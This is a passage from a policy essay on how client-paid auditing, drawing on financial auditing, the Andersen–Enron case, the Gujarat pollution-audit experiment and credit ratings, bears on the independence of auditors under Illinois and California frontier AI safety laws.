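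Having the client pay the auditor can therefore work when the client needs to convince someone who can refuse it money. AI developers are only partly in this position. Investors, insurers and large customers may demand a credible audit, but most of the people a catastrophe would hurt buy nothing from the developer and cannot charge it more for being careless. A developer that wants an audit only to comply with the Illinois law has no commercial reason to choose a strict auditor over a lenient one.

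### What happens when a client is important to its auditor

A client that matters little to a large accounting firm can matter a lot to the local office that negotiates with it and signs the audit report. Large firms often point out that no single client matters much to them, and *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) confirmed this for the five largest firms of the time. The biggest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies each firm audited. Within an office, however, the average client accounted for about 8%. Some offices had only one listed client, and if it left, a partner there could lose income and colleagues could lose their jobs. Enron, for example, brought in a very large part of the business of Arthur Andersen's Houston office, though only a small part of the whole firm's.

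Reynolds and Francis tested whether this dependence made auditors lenient. They studied 2,439 companies that had made a loss or had negative cash flow from operations in 1996. Auditors gave 9.2% of them a going-concern warning, in which the auditor expresses substantial doubt about the company's survival. Companies are more likely to change auditors after receiving one. After controlling for financial condition and size, Reynolds and Francis found that clients that were more important to the audit office were more likely to get a warning.

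The same was true of accruals, which are amounts a company books before or after the cash changes hands, such as an estimate of how much customers will never pay. Managers can use these estimates to make their reported results look better. Clients that were more important to their auditor had smaller accruals, which suggests that auditors allowed them less freedom. Reynolds and Francis think auditors are more careful with large clients because a failed audit of one would do more damage to their reputation and lead to a larger lawsuit.

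This is good evidence against the simplest fear about clients paying their auditors, but the study covered only the largest firms and estimated each client's importance from its sales because fees were not public. It also assumed that auditors treated their small clients objectively, so it would not have detected leniency toward all clients. Francis, who held a research professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) while it was considering limits on consulting by auditors.

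### Whether consulting fees buy leniency

In 2001 American companies began to disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used these first disclosures to look for signs that managers had adjusted their profits. Companies that paid more for non-audit services were more likely to report earnings that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of accruals that a company's ordinary business does not explain. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed the opposite pattern.

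*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between the non-audit fees a distressed company paid its auditor and the auditor's willingness to issue a going-concern warning about the company.

The two results may both be right. A going-concern warning is the auditor's own public decision, so if a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean opinion, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning. A generous estimate of bad debts, however, may never come to light. The reporting condition implies that auditors will be stricter where exposure is more likely. Consulting fees also may not have caused the results that Frankel and colleagues found. For example, fast-growing companies may buy more advice and also face more pressure to meet forecasts.

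In AI audits, the less visible decisions are more worrying. An auditor who overlooks a weak control over a dangerous model will probably face no consequences unless an accident or a whistleblower reveals the weakness. So AI audits may be more like judgements about accruals than like going-concern warnings, which are more visible.

### Whether companies can shop for a better opinion

Shopping for an opinion works if the new auditor is less likely to give a bad report than the old auditor would have been. It can therefore work even though companies that change auditors after a bad report often get another one. If a struggling company has an 80% chance of a bad report from its present auditor and a 60% chance from a new one, switching helps it, though most such companies that switch will still get a bad report.

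In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox used a statistical model of auditors' opinions to predict what British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decisions about switching auditors. The model predicted that they would have received unfavourable reports more often, so he concluded that they did shop successfully. That conclusion depends on how well the model predicts opinions that nobody gave. Still, it shows that a client can gain from choosing among auditors even when each auditor is honest, since honest auditors may disagree about a difficult case.

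US rules make it harder for a company to hide that it is shopping for a more agreeable auditor. A listed company that changes auditors must announce the change within days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the former auditor, which must say publicly whether it agrees with the company's account.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

In DeAngelo's account, the auditor knows about the breach and decides whether to report it. Max Bazerman and Don Moore, who study judgement and decision-making, think this misses much of the problem, because people who have a reason to prefer one conclusion interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour without realising it.

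Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, assigned people to the buyer's or the seller's side of a company's sale and asked them to value the company. Those on the seller's side gave higher values. The gap remained when the researchers paid participants for accurate private estimates. Because the bias now cost them money, the participants seem to have believed their own valuations rather than merely tried to please their clients. In an earlier experiment by Bazerman, Moore and Loewenstein, professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases and were more likely to approve the accounts when they imagined that the company had hired them.

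These experiments leave out much that might correct bias in a real audit, such as review by a second partner, months of evidence and a reputation to protect. They measure a tendency toward bias, not how often audits go wrong. The Gujarat experiment, which changed who chose and paid environmental auditors, is a closer test. If Bazerman and Moore are right, fines will achieve less than the reporting condition implies, because an auditor who sincerely thinks the accounts are fine does not expect to be caught. The bias also affects whether an auditor discovers a breach, which is the first half of DeAngelo's definition, since an auditor who interprets every doubtful item generously may never recognise one.

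Safety judgements leave a lot of room for an auditor to favour the company that pays it. An Illinois auditor, for example, will have to decide whether a departure from the framework was "material" without a definition of the word.

### The American remedies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tried to weaken the client's hold over the auditor in five ways.

Auditors may not sell certain services to listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, legal services and the design of financial information systems. The ban reduces the profit an auditor would lose by displeasing the client, and prevents it from auditing its own work. Auditors may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

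The audit committee hires the auditor, so an executive who wants to dismiss the auditor must first persuade independent directors. Those directors are still part of the company being audited, but *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) finds that audit committee members value accurate opinions highly.

The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave the audit after five years. A new partner has less reason to defend earlier decisions and has not spent years working with the same executives. But the firm can keep the client indefinitely, so partner rotation does not reduce the firm's financial interest in the client.

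A cooling-off rule deals with auditors who hope for a job with the client. An audit firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or equivalent officer worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. The Act also bars officers and directors from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. An executive who threatens to dismiss an auditor for refusing to approve false figures could therefore be breaking the law.

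It is hard to tell how much these rules helped, because Congress introduced audits of internal controls and inspections of auditors at the same time. Doxey and colleagues find that material misstatements have become less common, and estimate that the market value lost around disclosures of serious corrections equals 0.025% of average market value a year. They consider auditors' opinions extraordinarily accurate. But their figures include only misstatements that someone discovered, and auditors and everyone else could have missed a larger number.

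### Europe's stricter rules

A European Union regulation that has applied since June 2016 goes further, requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm, not just the partner, after ten years. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The United States has never required firm rotation, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act only ordered a study of it.

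The EU has its own list of banned services, and it caps an auditor's fees for permitted non-audit work at 70% of the average audit fee that client paid over the previous three years. A company that has paid an average of €1 million a year for its audit can buy up to €700,000 of other services from the same firm. Those services could still make up about 41% of what the company pays the auditor in a year.

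A separate EU rule applies when a company has supplied more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees in each of the past three years. The firm must tell the company's audit committee, which must consider having another auditor review the work. Australian guidance that Reynolds and Francis cite applied the same figure to the fees of a single office, where dependence on one client is likely to be greater.

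Researchers have not established that the European rules improved audits. Their effects are hard to separate because the rules took effect together, and compulsory rotation changes competition and fees as well as independence. Rotation could improve audits because an auditor who must leave soon has little future profit to protect, and the next firm may notice what the last one had stopped questioning. But a new auditor also knows less about the company, which could make its audits worse.

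Evidence from the United States offers some support for replacing auditors periodically. The longer an auditor had served a company, the longer misstatements tended to go undiscovered and the larger they grew. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. However, the delay in discovery grew mainly during an auditor's first ten years, so a ten-year limit on an auditor's service would come too late to prevent most of that increase.

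### What Illinois and California left out

The audit provision in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* and the California rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contain only a few of these protections.

| Protection in financial auditing | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| No fee that depends on the result | Yes | Not expressly |
| No financial interest in the client | Yes, in either direction | Yes, if it could reasonably be expected to impair independence; the rule also covers business and employment ties |
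| Limits on other services | None stated | Auditors may not evaluate their own work |
| Independent directors hire the auditor | No | No |
| Rotation of partners or firms | No | No |
| Cooling-off before an auditor joins the client | No | Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit |
| Ban on pressuring or misleading the auditor | Partial: no materially false statements about compliance with the framework | No |
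| Check on dependence on one client | No | No |
| Public explanation of a change of auditor | No | No |

The most serious gap in the Illinois law is probably its treatment of consulting. The law bars an auditor with a "financial interest" in the developer but does not define the term, which might cover only shares or might also cover a large consulting contract. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest of the people who worked on the audit, but the law does not expressly require it to list the firm's other contracts with the developer. The requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" could make the accounting profession's stricter independence rules apply, if courts read it that way. A developer that hired a conflicted auditor might then be liable for failing to obtain an independent audit.

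Illinois's audit provision also makes opinion shopping possible. A developer must retain an auditor every year but may choose a different one each time, and its duty to publish begins only when it receives the report. A developer that expected a bad report could try to end the contract before the auditor finished and hire someone else, and the provision would not require it to tell anyone.

California's rules are more detailed. Besides the bans in the table, an auditor cannot assign someone to an audit who held a responsible role in its subject matter at the developer during the previous 12 months. This rule covers people who move from the developer to the auditor, while the Sarbanes-Oxley cooling-off rule covers people who move from the auditor to the company it audits. An earlier version of the California bill would also have stopped auditors from joining a developer for 12 months after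 an audit, but legislators removed that restriction. An auditor can now start negotiating for a job with the developer within days of finishing an audit. Developers compete for a small number of AI safety specialists, so the prospect of a job could influence an auditor more than next year's fee would.

California protects employees of audit firms who report misconduct to state officials, which could help a junior auditor whose superiors want to ignore a finding. The state's Government Operations Agency can also adopt further independence standards, so it could require auditor rotation or limit consulting without a new law. But AB 1405 regulates auditors, not developers, so it cannot be used to punish a developer's executive who threatens an auditor. It also might not apply to an audit under Illinois law, because it appears to cover only audits of compliance with California law.

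Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law meets certain conditions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), one condition is that the federal law require audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois. Because Illinois requires little independence from auditors, Congress could meet that condition without adding much protection.

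Neither state limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, and AI auditors could depend on a single client much more than large accounting firms do. A specialist with four equally large clients would earn 25% of its revenue from each. On the figures used earlier, it would need about 25 such clients before reporting a breach cost it less than not reporting it, and there may not be that many developers above the Illinois thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while the specialists who have it may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. A large accounting or consulting firm could afford to lose any one developer's audit fee, but it would also have many other services to sell to that developer, and neither law caps those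 sales.

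## Arthur Andersen and the limits of reputation and liability

Arthur Andersen's record with Enron counts against the argument that large audit firms have too much to lose to protect a dishonest client. The firm was nearly a century old and had 28,000 employees in the United States and about 85,000 worldwide, according to the Rochester Business Journal's *Collateral damage* (2005). Yet it gave clean opinions on several years of accounts that Enron, an energy trading company, later had to correct. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and by the end of August 2002 Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

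### The warning from Waste Management

Andersen had already been in trouble over another client, Waste Management. In 1998 the rubbish-collection company admitted that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion, mostly by postponing expenses. According to the SEC's settlement notice, *Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), Andersen's auditors had found many of the errors years earlier. In the 1993 audit they calculated misstatements of $128 million, enough to reduce that year's net income before special items by 12%. The lead partner, Robert Allgyer, consulted senior colleagues, including the firm's managing partner. They decided that the errors were not material and that Andersen could issue a clean opinion.

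Allgyer also gave the company a list of changes it had to make. Its finance chief and chief accountant signed the list, but the company did not make many of the changes, and Andersen kept issuing clean opinions. The SEC pointed out that an auditor who lets a misstatement pass soon finds it hard to report. Reporting it later means revealing that the earlier clean opinion was wrong, and this becomes harder with each year the auditor stays silent.

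Andersen also had commercial reasons to keep the client happy. Waste Management had capped the audit fee but let the firm earn more from "special work". Between 1991 and 1997, Andersen and its consulting affiliate billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $17.8 million for other work. Allgyer ran marketing for the Chicago office, and Andersen considered total billings to Waste Management when setting his pay. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer Waste Management had employed as a public company had previously worked at Andersen.

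In June 2001 Andersen settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. Andersen accepted an injunction against further violations and paid $7 million, about 28% of what it had billed Waste Management's headquarters over those seven years. Allgyer paid $50,000 and could not practise before the SEC for at least five years. Three other partners received shorter bans and were still partners at Andersen when it settled.

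### What Andersen knew about Enron

Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, and one of his subordinates ran partnerships that did business with Enron. Accounting rules let Enron leave such a partnership's debts off its balance sheet only if an independent owner controlled the partnership and had invested at-risk money equal to at least 3% of the partnership's assets. Enron helped set up a partnership called Chewco in 1997 but could not find an outside investor. It financed Chewco almost entirely with debt and kept it off the balance sheet anyway.

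Enron later created entities called Raptors to compensate it if its investments lost value. But the Raptors would have had to pay mostly with Enron's own shares, so the protection would be worthless if the investments and the shares fell together, as they did in late 2000 and 2001.

*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) estimated that these supposed hedges inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over 15 months. Separate corrections for Chewco and another partnership reduced Enron's reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million, or 19%.

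Andersen helped design many of the transactions it then audited. It billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the Fastow partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties, but they were not neutral. They were investigating for Enron's board, one of the three had been an Enron director since 1985, and the rival firm Deloitte advised them on accounting. Andrews, an Andersen partner, called their work "nothing more than a self-review" (*Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*). But Andersen had declined to let them interview its staff, and its chief executive had already told Congress that the firm had been wrong about one of the partnerships.

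Accounts differ on how much Enron paid Andersen. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) gives about $52 million for 2000, with $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*, by government lawyers Clement, Wray and Collery, puts the total at about $58 million. The $100 million a year that Enron is often said to have paid was a projection. A 2004 appeals court opinion, *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP*, describes it as the revenue expected for the following year.

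Andersen knew Enron was a risky client. In February 1999 its lead partner on the account, David Duncan, told Enron's audit committee that some of the company's accounting was high-risk. He wrote in his notes for the meeting that many of the practices "push limits". Andersen placed Enron in its "Maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000.

On February 5, 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an e-mail written the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and how much of Enron's income came from his partnerships. They decided to keep the client. CNN Money (2002) reported that the prospect of $100 million in fees was a primary consideration. But according to the e-mail's conclusion, as quoted by the Senate subcommittee, they kept Enron because Andersen had suitable people and procedures to manage the risk. Andersen said the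 meeting was a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*.

A week later Duncan told Enron's audit committee that Andersen would give a clean opinion, and did not pass on his colleagues' reservations. In March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing its Enron work. The government's brief, evidently referring to Bass, quotes the explanation that he was "not sufficiently on board with Enron's accounting attitude". Andersen's auditors also let Enron combine the four Raptors so that gains in some hid losses in others, although the firm's accounting experts considered this a "black and white" violation of the rules. Andersen had people who could recognise the problem, but Enron had more influence over the audit than they did.

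### The shredding, the conviction and the reversal

Clement and colleagues set out the government's version of events. By late September 2001, Andersen's managers knew of serious accounting errors at Enron and were preparing for legal action. On October 9, Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer, wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". She also noted the risk of a charge that Andersen had violated the Waste Management order. The earlier penalty had made the consequences of a second failure worse, which gave the firm a stronger reason to be careful but also a stronger reason to hide evidence.

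Andersen had a policy of destroying drafts and notes that it did not need to support an audit opinion. Staff on the Enron account had mostly ignored the policy, and on October 12 Temple suggested reminding them of it. On October 19 Andersen received a copy of an SEC letter asking Enron for information, and four days later Duncan ordered the whole team to comply with the policy. Employees shredded papers and deleted tens of thousands of e-mails and other electronic documents, although the policy prohibited destroying related material when litigation was threatened. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

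A grand jury indicted Andersen in March 2002 on one count of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold, alter or destroy documents. A trial jury convicted the firm in June, and the judge sentenced it to five years' probation and a $500,000 fine. The charge concerned the documents, so the jury did not decide whether Andersen had helped Enron falsify its accounts.

On May 31, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, in an opinion by Chief Justice William Rehnquist. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The Court held that the crime required awareness of wrongdoing. It also objected that the instructions let jurors convict without connecting the document destruction to any particular official proceeding. In a passage quoted in Cooley's *Never Too Late?*,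 Rehnquist wrote that managers may ordinarily tell employees to follow a valid document retention policy, even one meant partly to keep information from the government.

The New York Times reported that the Supreme Court's ruling left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent. Prosecutors could have tried the firm again, but they asked to have the case sent back so that they could move to dismiss it, according to the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Andersen, LLP* (2005). Duncan had pleaded guilty to obstruction in 2002, and a judge let him withdraw the plea after the Supreme Court ruled. Many accounts leave out the reversal, including a 2026 Cato Institute article that mentions the conviction and the firm's collapse.

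Andersen's collapse began before its conviction. Many of its large clients left between January 2002, when it admitted the shredding, and the verdict in June. The conviction then made it impossible for the firm to keep auditing public companies. By 2005 it had only a few hundred employees, who were winding up its affairs.

### Why a valuable name was not enough

In January 2002 Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, rejected the idea that fees had made the firm less vigilant. In an interview reported by CFO magazine, he said that Andersen was a $10 billion organization and Enron had provided only "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees". He was right about the proportion, which was about 0.5% of the firm's revenue according to the Senate's figure.

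But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office and to Duncan, who had led the account since 1997. More than 100 people worked on it, many of them full-time in Enron's building. A partner in Duncan's position could lose much of his income if the client left, while all the firm's partners would share the harm from a damaged reputation.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 partners who share its losses equally. A bad audit has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm $500 million. Reporting the problem would make the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave.

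| | Whole firm | Lead partner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if silence is exposed | $500 million | $500,000 |
| Expected loss from silence | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Loss if the client leaves | $30 million | $200,000 |
| Expected loss from reporting | $15 million | $100,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Report | Stay silent |

With these invented figures, the firm would want the problem reported, but the partner would not. A personal penalty could change his mind. If exposure also cost him $1 million in future earnings, his expected loss from staying silent would rise to $150,000, and he would do better to report the problem.

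Local incentives cannot explain everything, because Andersen's leaders also knew about the risks. The managing partner was consulted about Waste Management, and 14 senior partners discussed Enron. They may have believed they could control the risk, or they may have underestimated what a failure would cost. The $7 million Andersen paid over Waste Management was about six hours of its worldwide revenue. None of the five largest firms had ever collapsed over a bad audit, so partners who judged the danger by experience would have expected a fine and some lawsuits.

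If an auditor's reputation makes a company's accounts more believable, news that discredits the auditor should reduce the share prices of all its clients. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich tested this in *Shredded Reputation* (2002) and found that Andersen's other clients lost value in the three days after it admitted shredding Enron documents. Clients of its Houston office lost more than the rest.

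Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree challenged that conclusion in 2008. Other bad news had reached the market on the same days and affected industries, such as energy, in which Andersen had many clients. After accounting for this, they found little evidence that the loss of Andersen's reputation had caused the fall. The share prices are therefore not clear evidence that investors valued Andersen's name, although the speed with which clients left shows that companies did not want to be associated with it.

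Andersen's audits may not have been unusually bad. In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey compared how often about 1,000 large companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After controlling for company size, industry and region, they found no evidence that Andersen's clients made corrections more often than clients of other large firms. Corrections reveal only the errors that somebody discovered, and a firm with an average record could still give way to its most important clients. But if Andersen was typical, the market severely punished one firm after a scandal rather than driving out the worst auditor, and it had shown little sign beforehand of being able to tell Andersen from its rivals.

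### What investors can recover from an auditor

Investors who bought or sold shares can also sue an auditor over a false opinion under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. They have to prove that the auditor intended to deceive them or was reckless. Most courts treat recklessness as much worse than carelessness, so an honest but incompetent auditor will usually win.

Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the documents for a public offering, is stricter. Buyers can sue the auditor over false accounts without proving intent. To avoid liability, the auditor must show that it investigated and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts were true. But Section 11 protects only people whose shares came from that offering.

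Investors can sometimes sue an auditor for negligence under state law, but many states restrict these claims to people the auditor knew would rely on its work. Judges have long worried that one careless opinion could otherwise make an auditor liable to an unlimited number of strangers.

The Supreme Court and Congress narrowed investors' federal claims against auditors in the 1990s. In 1994 the Court ruled that private investors cannot sue someone merely for helping another person commit securities fraud, although the SEC still can. Investors therefore have a harder time holding an auditor liable for helping design a misleading transaction than for signing a false opinion. Under a 1995 law, an auditor generally owes only the share of the damages that matches its share of the fault, unless it knowingly broke the law. If investors lose $1 billion and a jury finds the auditor 20% responsible,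 it owes $200 million, plus a limited extra amount if the other defendants cannot pay. Since the company is often bankrupt by then, investors may never recover much of the rest.

Finally, an auditor's assets limit how much it can pay in damages. Andersen had 85,000 employees, but it lost its clients while the lawsuits over Enron were still at an early stage, and it could not compensate the people who had relied on it. Most of the money that Enron's investors eventually recovered came from banks that had done business with the company.

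### Who could sue an AI auditor

Investors can sue a financial auditor because they lost money on shares they might not have bought if they had known the truth. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have heard of the audit, so their claims would depend on other parts of the law. The obstacles would vary with who they were and what they had lost.

| Possible claimant | Loss | Main obstacle |
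|---|---|---|
| Injured people and the families of the dead | Injury, death, damaged property | Showing that the auditor owed them a duty and that a better audit would have prevented the harm |
| Businesses disrupted by a cyberattack | Lost income | Courts seldom award purely financial losses for negligence |
| Investors in the developer | Fall in the share price | Proving fraud, unless the audit report was part of a share offering |
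| The developer | Legal costs and damages it has had to pay | Limits in its contract with the auditor, and its own part in the failure |

Injured people may have a stronger claim than investors in a similar position, because courts are more willing to compensate physical harm than financial loss. Many American courts accept that someone hired to do work that protects other people can be liable to them for doing it carelessly. Victims of an AI-assisted attack could argue that the Illinois audit exists to protect the public. It is unclear whether this would succeed, because the auditor could reply that it had promised only to check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and had not taken responsibility for the model's safety.

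Even if the auditor owed the victims a duty, they would struggle to prove causation. They would have to show that a careful auditor would have found the problem, that the developer would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have prevented the catastrophe. If each step were 75% likely given the one before, the chance of all three would be about 42%, and a claimant normally has to show that causation is more likely than not. The claim would be weakest where the developer had followed an inadequate framework, because the auditor could have done everything the law required.

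Investors might have a more familiar claim under Section 11, which covers accountants and other professionals who agree to be named as having certified part of an offering document. If a developer quoted its safety audit in a public share offering with the auditor's consent, buyers could argue that the auditor was liable for a false report. An auditor worried about this could refuse to be named.

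The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from most claims by victims, who would have to prove willful misconduct. In the Waste Management case, the SEC found that Andersen "knew or was reckless in not knowing" that its opinions were false. Under the bill, proof of recklessness alone would not be enough.

A small evaluator held liable for a catastrophe could not pay for the damage. Suppose an evaluator is worth $20 million and has no insurance. By spending another $200,000 on an audit, it could reduce the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The extra work would prevent $1 million of expected damage, so it would be worth doing. But the evaluator can lose no more than $20 million, so the work would reduce its own expected loss by at most $20,000. The risk of a lawsuit would therefore not give it enough financial reason to spend the $200,000.

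Lawmakers could require evaluators to carry insurance. A $100 million policy would give victims more money to claim, and the insurer would have a reason to check the evaluator's work. However, insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and they might exclude the worst cases or charge more than a small firm could afford. A developer could instead promise to cover its evaluator's losses. That would help victims, but the evaluator would have less to fear and would depend even more on the developer. The SEC does not consider a financial auditor independent if a client has agreed to cover the cost of the auditor's negligence.

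Large accounting and consulting firms could pay more, but a single AI audit would put the rest of their business at risk for a comparatively small fee. Some might refuse the work without legal protection. Destroying a large firm is also a crude punishment. Most of Andersen's employees had nothing to do with Enron, and Andersen's collapse reduced the number of very large audit firms from five to four.

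Personal penalties avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on how much the firm owns. The SEC's five-year ban on Allgyer would have been just as serious for him if Andersen had been a small firm. Illinois could add such a penalty for the lead auditor of an AI developer, who already has to sign the report.

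## What happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor

Fines and the risk to its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from giving in to Enron, which could always hire another auditor. A law could remove that power by requiring someone other than the client to choose and pay the auditor. When researchers tested this with pollution auditors in India, the auditors' reports became much more accurate. English councils have not controlled the choice of their auditors for most of the past four decades, but in 2023 hardly any of them had their accounts audited on time.

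### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and reports to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original rules, factories chose and paid their auditors, but an audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

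The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly put the other 233 under a reformed system with four parts:

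- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

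The money in the pool came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a levy on factories.

The colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules and found that ordinary audits were unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. The auditors favoured plausible numbers, with 73% of their readings falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

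The reform cut that figure to about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore came from changing the terms on which auditors worked rather than replacing dishonest firms. But auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit.

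The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. By that reasoning, an honest audit might not change much at a large AI developer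 in Illinois, where the fines are small for a company of that size.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show whether paying auditors from a central pool by itself makes them honest. Every plant under the reform also had randomly assigned auditors, a higher fee and back-checks, because the sample was too small to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings. Without random assignment, factories would still have hired lenient auditors, so auditors would have had a reason to be lenient even with back-checks. And if the fee had not covered the cost of measuring, even randomly assigned auditors would have had to skip some of it.

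Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus, which began only in the second year, also helped. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. There were also tentative signs that back-checks mattered. After a back-check at one of its clients, an audit firm reported more accurately at plants under the old rules.

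The same reforms may not work as well for other kinds of audit. Pollution auditors spend about three days a year at a plant and produce numbers that a second team can check with the same equipment. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, should have assignments longer than a year. They also warn that over a longer period the second team might start colluding with the auditors.

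Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor, with no say for auditors or officials, and the plant pays a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of these later audits. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and still mention audits that a project's owner assigns to an auditor, so it is unclear how much choice owners will lose.

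### Credit ratings

Bond ratings provide a test of the opposite change, because rating agencies moved from charging investors to charging bond issuers. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too.

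S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. A stronger economy would not explain the rise, because it should also have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds. The increase was limited to bonds whose issuers were likely to pay high fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings can still be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner, relative to agencies that charged investors. A company may share more private information with an agency it has a contract with. Both studies could be right if S&P learned more about all its issuers but also rated the most valuable ones more generously. An AI developer might likewise share more with an auditor it chose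 than with one imposed by a public body. A law that removes the developer's choice would therefore need to give the auditor strong rights of access.

The 2008 financial crisis led Congress to consider assigning rating agencies to financial products. In 2010 the Senate backed an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a board that would pick the agency for each new structured finance product (a security backed by a pool of loans such as mortgages). The final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary.

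SEC staff published the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, in 2012, and the commissioners took no position on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff compared an assignment system with other ways of paying rating agencies and with changes to an existing SEC programme, and recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never created the board. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, two SEC advisory committees were still examining how rating agencies make their money in early 2020. If an AI audit law left pooled funding to a regulator's discretion, the regulator could likewise never set it up.

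### Local government in England

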